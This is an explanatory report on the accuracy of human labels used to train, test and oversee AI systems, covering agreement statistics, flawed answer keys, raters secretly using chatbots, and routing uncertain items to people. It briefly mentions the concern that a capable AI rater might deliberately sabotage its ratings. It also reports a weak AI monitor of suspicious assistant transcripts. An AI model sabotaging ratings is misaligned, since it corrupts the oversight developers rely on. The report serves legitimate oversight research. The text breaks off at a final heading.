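# Human labels for AI training and oversight: how accurate they are with machine hints and selected hard items

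## What human labels are for and how they go wrong

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. A rater may be a crowd worker hired by the hour through an online platform or a specialist in the subject. The rater reads an answer and records whether it is true, safe, or better than another answer to the same question. This recorded judgement is called a label. Developers train their systems on labels and later use more labels to test those systems, so poor labels can damage both the system and the test.

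Developers have two main ways to get more accurate labels from the same amount of human work. They can show raters a hint from a model, such as a relevant quotation from a website. They can also send raters only the items on which human judgement matters most.

### From an answer to a label

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study of fact-checking from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives a typical item. A user asks the chatbot Gemini why some lakes are green. Gemini answers that an abundance of nutrients, particularly phosphorus and nitrogen, makes algae bloom, and adds, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The rater has to fact-check that last sentence.

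The rater must read the rest of the answer to learn which elements the sentence refers to, search the web, and then choose "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" or an option for sentences with nothing to check. Under the instructions, a claim counts as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it, and an opinion counts as accurate if it is reasonable and widely held. For their analysis, the researchers counted every option except "accurate" as "inaccurate".

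They then compared each rater's label with a gold label, the reference answer for the item. Three raters with special training in fact-checking had judged every sentence, and the gold label was their majority answer. For the lake sentence, it was "accurate". The researchers looked through some of the gold labels and found them very good, but these labels are still human judgements and can be wrong.

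The finished label has three possible uses. In training, the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind raters approved. In evaluation, the developer counts how many of the model's sentences raters found accurate and compares the count with an earlier version's. In monitoring, raters check what the system writes once the public is using it. A single wrong label matters most in monitoring, where it may let a harmful output pass, while the pattern across many labels matters more in training and evaluation.

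### Comparisons and reward models

For training, developers often ask raters to compare two answers instead of judging one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that tone, tact and helpfulness have no single correct form, and that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In their example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records the choice but not the reason, so nobody can tell from the data whether the rater chose that answer for the name, the caution or the extra length.

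Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a training signal. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, r, that stands for how much people would like it. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

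P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The reward model is trained to give scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because the reward model is only an approximation and its high scores may no longer indicate good answers when the answers are unlike those it was trained on. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

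In the second stage of RLHF, a reward model trained on human raters' labels scores the answers instead of the raters. Any bias in those labels can therefore affect answers that no rater saw.

### What counts as a correct label

The meaning of "accurate" depends on why the developer wants the label. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

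Human labels can provide evidence of a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. The right dose does not depend on anyone's opinion, so a label is accurate if it matches the truth. The fact can also be about a community's views, as when a developer wants to know whether people are offended when a chatbot repeats offensive words from popular music. If members of a representative group disagree, their disagreement is a finding about the community, and averaging their answers would lose that finding.

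Raters may instead exercise authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but holds that deciding whether the chatbot should answer calls for democratic input. On such a question, the raters' judgement counts because they represent the public. A rater in the minority has been outvoted but hasn't made a mistake, and there is no gold label to score that rater against. The developer can only ask whether the raters were selected fairly and their votes counted fairly.

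In the remaining role, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. Coyne puts InstructGPT, an RLHF project that OpenAI published in 2022, in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That screen is sensible if accuracy means agreement with the developer, but it would defeat the purpose if the raters were there to speak for the public.

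Hints and selection make most sense for labels that serve as evidence, because both are meant to bring the label closer to a right answer. Researchers therefore test them on questions with known answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) accepted a dataset only if they expected at least 90% of its reference labels to be correct. When raters have the authority to decide, a hint that pulled their votes towards a model's opinion would undermine the reason for consulting them.

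### Random and systematic error

Raters looking for a right answer can make random or systematic errors. Random errors are independent of one another, so they tend to cancel out over many labels. Collecting more labels does not remove systematic errors, which go in the same direction for many raters.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses two invented cases to distinguish random from systematic error. In the first, a rater correctly marks as true the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but later, tired or distracted, marks it false. This error is random, and another rater is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The second claim, that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, is also true, but a rater without medical knowledge marks it false both times. If most of the available raters have the same gap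 in their knowledge, the error becomes systematic, and buying more labels will mostly add wrong ones.

Chew and colleagues treat the error in a label as a sum of parts:

error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the rater + momentary lapse

The formula helps predict the effect of collecting more labels. If many people judge one item, their lapses average out. Their personal tendencies average out only to the extent that different people lean in different directions. The effect of the item's difficulty remains, since everyone judges the same item.

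Both kinds of error appear in real preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Even where they had first called one answer much better, they repeated the choice in only 34 of 46 cases. Ten people are a small sample, and some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a single comparison is evidently an unreliable record of what someone prefers.

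Length is the best-known systematic influence. Research brought together in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that raters in several projects tended to pick the longer of two answers, and that raters also favoured answers that agreed with the user's beliefs. The French government runs a public website where people compare chatbots. A paper on its data, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that a confident tone or emojis may win votes for an answer that is no more informative than its rival.

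The usual way to combine labels is a majority vote, in which several raters judge the same item and the answer most of them chose becomes the final label. Voting removes much of the random error, because independent mistakes seldom outnumber correct answers, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that reward models have a similar weakness, since they tolerate random noise in their training labels fairly well but are likely to learn a consistent bias.

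Some disagreement comes from the instructions rather than the raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, serving as the careful human raters themselves. On one task, about the domestic politics of a foreign adversary, their agreement was about 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and when they labelled the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64. Reading the texts a second time may explain part of the rise. But most of the recent language models given the new rules also moved closer to the human labels, so the rules probably helped. A developer who blamed the original disagreement on carelessness might have hired more raters with little benefit.

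### Why raters need help

The items that people label are getting harder to judge. In the DeepMind study, unaided raters rated about 25 short sentences an hour. Newer systems write long reports and computer programs, and carry out tasks with many steps, any of which may contain an error. Shi and colleagues warn that people who judge such outputs under time pressure may reward work that only looks good, and that training then builds their errors into the system.

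AI raters, which are models that label the items themselves, now do better than typical crowd workers on many tasks. Jain and colleagues' AI rater matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, against 75.1% for the average human rater. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with careful human raters about as well as those raters agreed with one another, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the careful raters less.

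Developers still have reasons to keep human raters. Shi and colleagues tested humans and models on 3,957 safety-related items and found a much smaller gap. The AI rater was correct on 65.3% of them, and groups of three people who voted were correct on 62.5%. On 12.7% of the items, the human group was right and the AI rater was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have reached 78.0%. Nobody knows this in practice, so that figure is best read as an upper limit. Jain and colleagues also raise the concern that a sufficiently capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings. Developers also use human labels to train and test AI raters.

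### Hints and selection

A hint is anything a model shows the rater before the rater decides, such as evidence, reasoning, a proposed answer, a confidence score or a critique. The assistant in the DeepMind study could produce most of these at once. Given a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it split the sentence into two claims, searched the web, quoted the pages it found, explained how the quotations related to each claim, and proposed the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence. The researchers could then choose how much of this to show the rater.

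That choice matters because hints are sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means the rater follows a wrong hint and does worse than without it. Under-reliance means the rater rejects or ignores a correct hint. Warning raters to be careful may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so a developer needs to measure both.

Developers select which items people see for two purposes that are easily confused. One is routing, also called hybridisation, which aims to get the final label right. For each item, the developer decides whether to take the label from the AI rater or from people. If the AI rater is confident that nutrients fertilise algae, its label stands and no person sees the sentence. If it is unsure, the sentence goes to human raters. Developers judge routing by the share of final labels that are correct.

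Active selection for training aims to teach a model efficiently. Developers have far more comparisons than raters can judge, so they want labels for those that will improve the reward model most and can leave the rest unlabeled. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is informative when the two answers differ substantially and the reward model gives each a nearly 50% chance of winning. Developers judge the selection by the quality of the trained model.

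Routing and active selection get confused because both often pick items that some model is unsure about, but they can lead to very different decisions. Suppose an AI rater is unsure about 1,000 sentences that all convert miles to kilometres, and people judge such sentences well. Routing would send all 1,000 to people, because each one needs a correct label. Active selection might send 20 and then move on to another subject, because the model would learn little more from the other 980. If people were no better than the AI rater at these conversions, routing the sentences to them would waste money, however unsure the AI rater was.

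## Measuring how accurate raters are without help

A developer needs to measure how accurate raters are on their own before showing them hints or choosing which items they see. This accuracy is the baseline for later deciding whether a hint helped.

### Gold sets

The most direct method is to score raters on items whose answers the developer already knows. To build this gold set, the developer takes a random sample of real items, has the best available judges label them carefully, and resolves their disagreements. Trained fact-checkers produced a gold set for the DeepMind study.

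The developer then mixes gold items into the raters' ordinary work without identifying them. Raters who recognise a gold item may label it more carefully than usual, and their scores would then overstate their everyday accuracy. A rater's score is the share of gold items on which their label matches the gold label.

A score from a few items is only a rough estimate. If a rater is right with probability a and labels n gold items, the standard error of the score is

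√(a(1 − a) / n)

If a rater is right 80% of the time, a score based on 100 gold items has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 72% and 88%. Halving that margin takes 400 items. A group's average is therefore much more reliable than a ranking of its members.

Some test items serve narrower purposes, and scores on them are poor measures of accuracy. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, placed three attention checks in every bundle of 30 posts. Each check told the participant which label to select, and the researchers discarded the bundle if the participant failed two of the three. These checks catch people who are not reading, but an attentive person can pass them and still misjudge distress. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested whether crowd workers understood the labels, using four examples on which earlier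 raters had agreed very strongly. Such examples are easier than average, so a high score on them would be a poor predictor of a rater's accuracy on the rest.

Average accuracy can also be misleading when items vary in difficulty. Suppose raters are right on 90% of 800 easy items and 50% of 200 hard ones. Their average is 82%, but if the developer sends them only the hard items, their labels will be 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty, and define difficulty by a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' own mistakes, such as the AI rater's confidence or whether the gold judges initially disagreed. Accuracy for each correct label also matters, because if 95% of outputs are safe, a rater who marks everything safe is 95% accurate but misses every dangerous output.

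### From agreement to accuracy

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can give the same items to two raters and count how often they agree. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each rater is right with probability a, independently of the other. Both are right with probability a², and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)². With only two answers available, two wrong raters must give the same one, so

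agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If the raters do better than chance, the equation can be solved for their accuracy:

a = ½ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))

OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 84%. Agreement is lower than accuracy because a mistake by either rater can make the two disagree. By the same formula, 60% agreement implies 72% accuracy, and 90% implies 95%.

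The inference fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that a long, confident answer fools both raters on 20% of items, and that on the other 80% each rater is independently right 90% of the time. They agree on all of the first group and 82% of the second, or 86% of items overall. The formula gives an accuracy of 92%, but each rater is right only 72% of the time.

Uneven difficulty inflates the estimate even without a shared misconception. If two raters always get half the items right and guess on the other half, they agree 75% of the time. The formula gives 85% accuracy, and the truth is 75%. For raters who find the same items easy and hard, the full expression is

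agreement = m² + (1 − m)² + 2v

where m is their average accuracy and v is the variance of that accuracy from item to item. The simple formula leaves out v, which is never negative, so for such raters it gives an upper estimate.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters can also agree often because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

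Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual mix of labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of items and each calls 90% of items safe. By chance, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The example's counts show why the figure is low. Out of 100 items, both raters label 85 "safe" and 5 "unsafe", and they disagree on the other 10. When one rater flags an item as unsafe, the other agrees only half the time, which matters far more for a safety project than the 90% overall agreement.

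Kappa can become almost useless when nearly every label is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of whether chatbots apply a user's remembered preferences at the right moments, two people checking the materials agreed on 97.75% of judgments for one question. Given how often each of them used each label, they would have agreed on 97.77% by chance, so kappa was −0.010. This doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, because there were too few examples of the rare label to show whether they could recognise it. A developer in this position should report the raw agreement beside kappa and collect more of those examples.

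Kappa does not correct for errors that raters share. Two raters who always prefer the longer answer will have a high kappa if the longer answer appears first in about half the pairs.

### Agreement in current projects

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that act in physical settings, two experts checked narrow points, such as whether a response identified the source of danger. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

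Raters agree much less when choosing between long answers. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.428. It was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

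The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels. That limit is too low if each pair has a right answer. Under the simple formula, 71.4% agreement means each expert is right about 83% of the time, so a model that was always right would match an expert's label about 83% of the time.

Other preference projects report somewhat higher rates. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found around 80% agreement when people rechecked 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, while AI raters agreed with one another on more than 90%. The AI raters' higher agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate, since models trained on similar data may share errors.

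Some published datasets exclude items that raters disagreed on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus. This may make sense for a benchmark, but the remaining items are easier than the ones raters face in their daily work.

Physicians also disagree often. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions, and physicians judged whether each answer met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the judgments were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36. OpenAI's own analysis found that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time. A related score that gives "met" and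 "not met" equal weight ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes.

Replacing a few unusual physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences in strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' judgments, while most of the variation depended on the particular case.

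Agreement was lowest on a task with no answer to look up. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, which is about chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, the rate across all judgments was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

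The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time, and Baig and colleagues use this as their estimate of human accuracy. With 85 comparisons, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and larger if one allows for proposals that appear in several pairs. The estimate measures how often experts agree with one confident colleague on clear cases, and the same researchers would do worse on proposals chosen at random.

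### When the answer key is wrong

When a gold label is wrong, raters who get the item right lose marks. Suppose a binary question, a rater who is right with probability r, and a key that is right with probability g. If their errors are independent, the rater's expected score is

score = r × g + (1 − r)(1 − g)

If their errors are independent, a rater who is right 95% of the time, scored against a key that is right 90% of the time, appears to be 86% accurate. Even a perfect rater would score only 90%. A developer who knows the key's accuracy can calculate the rater's true accuracy, but only if the errors are independent. A rater who is right 90% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the key scores 100%, which is higher than the more accurate rater's score.

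Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found signs of this among reward models. On preference items whose labels they suspected were wrong, one high-scoring reward model matched the label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, but it could also follow the same rule of thumb that produced the bad labels.

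Land and Bikel audited seven benchmarks using results from 114 models. More capable models match the answer key more often on a sound but difficult item, and less often on an item whose key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves to the results for each item. As model ability increased, one curve approached 100% agreement with the key and the other approached zero. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

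The method flagged 874 items, or 5% of those it could analyse. In one set of hard chat comparisons, it flagged 32%. Many of those pairs compared a terse correct answer with a detailed answer containing a planted error, and the terse answer was sometimes worse overall. In another benchmark, one reference answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. GPT-5.4, which weighed the verdicts of several strong models, judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. These rates suggest that 6% to 7% of the items are mislabelled or have no single right answer. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the models used to flag items, so this figure is an estimate rather than a count of confirmed errors.

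Disagreement with the answer key is a reason to check an item, but it doesn't prove the key wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked them and found the key wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 65.4%.

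Automatic checks can also miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents used to test document classifiers. Over about two years, seven annotators found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. It relied on a model trained on the same labels, and because the errors were consistent, the model had learned them as correct.

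Errors in the answer key distort measured accuracy most when the people or systems under test are very good. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, for the five most accurate models on the image recognition test ImageNet-Hard, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images with suspect labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that when leading systems score within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can determine their ranking. Its remedy is to have models flag doubtful labels and independent experts judge them by a rule fixed in advance.

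*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into three groups: the model was wrong, the grading program failed to recognise a correct answer, or the question or its answer key was defective. A labelling project can review its gold set by sorting human raters' apparent errors in the same way. An expert should start with the gold items where the best raters most often disagree with the key, then check a random sample of the rest, because raters who make the same error as the key will appear to be correct.

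### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement remains even when the key and the raters are as good as they can be. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. In 17% of disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A second reading or a short briefing might correct these mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which later experiments could in principle settle. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and no experiment will show which weights are right.

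Raters can disagree because a question is unclear, even if it isn't hard. In HealthBench, a separate group of physicians marked which conversations lacked necessary context or used ambiguous wording. Borgohain and Mariathas found that raters split on 28.0% of those cases, but on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. That was almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no marked uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well if they know what the patient asked. Supplying the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because these categories explained 3.4% of the variation.

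Asking raters the same question twice helps explain why they disagree. If two raters disagree but each repeats the same choice a few days later, they probably hold different values or read the question differently. If their choices change, their preferences were weak or their judgments careless. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer only slightly better favored the same answer again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The researchers excluded these weak preferences when they tested models.

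Raters who represent a population can consistently disagree without any of them being mistaken. Coyne therefore considers agreement statistics such as kappa suitable only for raters who apply the developer's preferences or report facts. A low kappa in a representative group is not a reason to dismiss any of its raters.

### Haste, missing knowledge and hidden chatbots

Raters also make mistakes because of their working conditions. A contractor interviewed for Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. We can't tell from one person's account how much accuracy fell. A developer can measure such effects by spreading gold items through each shift and comparing raters' accuracy early and late in the shift, and on fast and slow answers.

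Expertise is harder to test, because a broad qualification may not cover a particular item. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases within their own specialty. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could have missed a real effect. The safest check is a gold set divided by subject, which shows which subjects a group of raters doesn't know well enough.

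Raters who secretly use a chatbot present a different problem. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that contractors had lost work on OpenAI projects for doing so. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of the report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one worker said that colleagues used AI "all the time". The project's guidelines called AI-detection tools unreliable and told reviewers to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose, which gold items would quickly expose.

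Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured chatbot use among 250 online survey participants in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switches between browser tabs, and counted anyone who appeared to have used a chatbot to write at least one free-text answer. The share was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, two platforms that supply crowd workers. Xu and Malkin could not confirm individual cases with certainty, and the rate for labels may differ from the rate for written survey answers.

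Attempts to prevent chatbot use had mixed results. Xu and Malkin saw no chatbot use in the Prolific group that they had asked to avoid AI, but use on Prolific was already low. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse data. Ordinary attention checks offer little protection because a chatbot can answer them. Raters who only click on a label leave no text to inspect for signs of chatbot use. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* dealt with this by flagging participants who selected and copied the text of an item, though participants could avoid the check by taking a screenshot.

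This kind of cheating can even raise a rater's score on gold items. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater outscored the average person, so someone who secretly copied it would have looked like an unusually good fact-checker. Two people who copied it would have agreed on every item, and the agreement formula would have put their accuracy at 100%. A developer who then used their labels to check the AI rater would be comparing the model with itself.

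## Sending the items a model is unsure of to people

Once a developer has measured how accurate its human raters are, it can decide which items to send them, usually based on the AI rater's confidence in each label.

### The procedure

The AI rater first labels every item and attaches a confidence score to each label. The developer can prompt the model for this score, or have the model label the same item many times and use the share of answers that agree. Jain and colleagues used the second method, with 50 attempts per sentence, of which about 33 came back in a usable format. If 20 of the 33 answers for a sentence are "accurate" and 13 are "inaccurate", the AI rater's label is "accurate", with a confidence of 20/33, or 61%.

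An AI rater's raw confidence scores are often too high or too low, so the developer calibrates them. Scores are well calibrated if the rater is right on about 70% of the items it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. The developer compares the rater's confidence with its accuracy on items with gold labels, then fits a curve that converts each raw score into a calibrated one. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases.

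The developer then sets a threshold, and people label every item on which the AI rater's confidence is at or below it, usually by majority vote. A threshold of 62% would send the example sentence above to people. To choose the threshold, the developer tries many values on the gold-labelled items and keeps the one that gives the most accurate final labels. The developer should then measure accuracy on fresh items, because the chosen threshold will have scored best partly by luck.

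Routing changes only the labels of the items that people receive, so the gain over using the AI rater alone is

gain = share of items sent to people × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, both on those items)

Suppose people label 20% of the items. If they are right on 75% of them and the AI rater would have been right on 65%, overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If people are right on only 60%, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Raising the confidence threshold sends people more items, but the AI rater is more accurate on each added batch than on the one before. The developer should stop raising the threshold when people are no more accurate than the AI rater on the next batch.

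### Calibration and discrimination

For routing to work, confidence must also tend to be higher on correct labels than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct label has higher confidence than every wrong one. Suppose an AI rater's three correct labels have confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and its two wrong labels have 70% and 50%. The correct label has higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

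A well-calibrated score can have no discrimination at all. If an AI rater is right on 70% of items and gives every label 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but the developer can't use the scores to choose which labels to send to people. An AI rater that gives 99% to every correct label and 98% to every wrong one is badly overconfident, yet its scores are ideal for routing. Calibrating with Platt scaling or isotonic regression can fix that overconfidence by lowering the numbers, but it can't create discrimination, because neither method ever moves a less confident label above a more confident one.

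In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a case of calibration without discrimination. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in each of 306 transcripts, and they tried 39 versions of its confidence score. The best version had an AUROC of 0.52, which is practically chance. After calibration, it differed from the model's actual accuracy by only about 5 percentage points on average.

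Combining several tasks can hide the problem. Suppose an AI rater is right on 95% of one task and 55% of another of equal size, and gives every label a confidence equal to its accuracy on that task. The AUROC is 0.77 across both tasks, which looks useful, but 0.5 within each, because the confidence score only separates the easy task from the hard one. If people also find the hard task hard, sending it to them may gain nothing. A developer should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of item.

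Confidence scores calibrated on a mixture of datasets can also be less accurate within single datasets. When Shi and colleagues calibrated scores this way, the average error fell to between 4 and 9 percentage points for the mixture but remained between 14 and 18 points within single datasets.

### A gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Together, 475 unaided raters gave each sentence an average of 5.5 usable labels. The raters' majority vote was right on 80.6% of the sentences, while the AI rater was right on 87.7%. An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7%, still below the AI rater's.

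With a threshold of 0.62, people received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the set. On these, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. The gain was therefore

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

which raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct labels.

The AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes. Going by the percentages, it made about 236 errors in the whole set, and about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. People therefore saw 47% of the errors while reviewing less than 15% of the sentences.

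The size of the gain is uncertain. If human and AI errors were independent, the 10.8-point difference on 280 sentences would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the overall gain could plausibly be between 0.4 and 2.7 points. The reported figure is probably also slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, a limitation they acknowledge. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone, so the result doesn't depend on one exact threshold.

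In a later round, a more practised pool of raters labelled the whole set again. With the threshold still at 0.62, accuracy reached 90.3%. The sentences and the AI labels were the same as before, so nobody yet knows how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

### A broader test with almost no gain

Xu and colleagues tried routing on eight datasets covering reading comprehension, science, web research, puzzles and the detection of deception. They dropped a ninth dataset because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of it correctly, which left little room for improvement. They used 634 of the remaining 1,586 items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and the other 952 to measure the result.

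GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer was right on 68.9% of the test items. The majority answer from unaided raters was right on 49.9%. The best rules for routing items to people reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the model alone. Three of the four were web research questions, and the other was a graduate-level science question.

On the 122 test items where the model was least confident, the majority human label was right 35.2% of the time and the model 37.7%. By the formula above, sending all of these items to people would have lowered accuracy.

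The study was too small to distinguish such a slight improvement from none. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,500 items to detect a gain like the one in the fact-checking study, but only 952 were left for testing. They estimate that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only 5.4% of the time.

### Opportunity and risk

A router can change the accuracy of the final labels only on items that either people or the AI rater, but not both, label correctly. Shi and colleagues define opportunity as the share of items that only people label correctly, and risk as the share that only the AI rater labels correctly.

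In their comparison of three-person votes with an AI rater, which was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, opportunity was 12.7% and risk 15.5%. Both sources were right on another 49.8% of the items, and both were wrong on 22.0%. Adding the relevant shares gives each accuracy:

- AI rater: 49.8 + 15.5 = 65.3%
- people: 49.8 + 12.7 = 62.5%
- perfect router: 49.8 + 12.7 + 15.5 = 78.0%

The perfect router outperforms the AI rater by the opportunity and people by the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these amounts, which here is the opportunity, 12.7 points.

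A real router makes mistakes, and it improves on the AI rater only if it sends people more items that only they would label correctly than items that only the model would label correctly. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the first kind made up 8.9% of items. People were 19 points less accurate than the model, so the second kind must have made up roughly 28%. A router that picked items at random would have replaced about three correct labels with wrong ones for every wrong label it fixed.

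People and models were more evenly matched in Shi and colleagues' study, but the routers achieved little of the possible gain in accuracy. The researchers collected labels from 416 raters on eight datasets and paired them with Sonnet or with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence score, a calibration method and a pairing of people with a model. Half of the configurations used labels from raters who had seen hints. Even with the best routing policy for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. This average overstates how well routing works, because the researchers picked each best policy by its score on the test items.

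The average includes some real gains. For unaided raters paired with Sonnet, the best policies raised accuracy on the pooled test items by about 0.9 points, from 67.0% to roughly 68%. A perfect router would have gained 12.1 points. The best policies also used the raters' confidence or their agreement with one another, so people would have had to label every item before the router could decide. A threshold on Sonnet's confidence, which sent people only 10% of the items, gained 0.7 points, but that gain could have been due to chance.

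Routing can also look successful if developers compare it only with the AI rater, even when people alone would do better. One of the datasets, SafeAgentBench, asks whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. On its test items, people were right 84.7% of the time and Sonnet 78.3%. Routing between them reached 79.3%, which was better than Sonnet but 5.4 points worse than giving every item to people.

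### Why fact-checking went better

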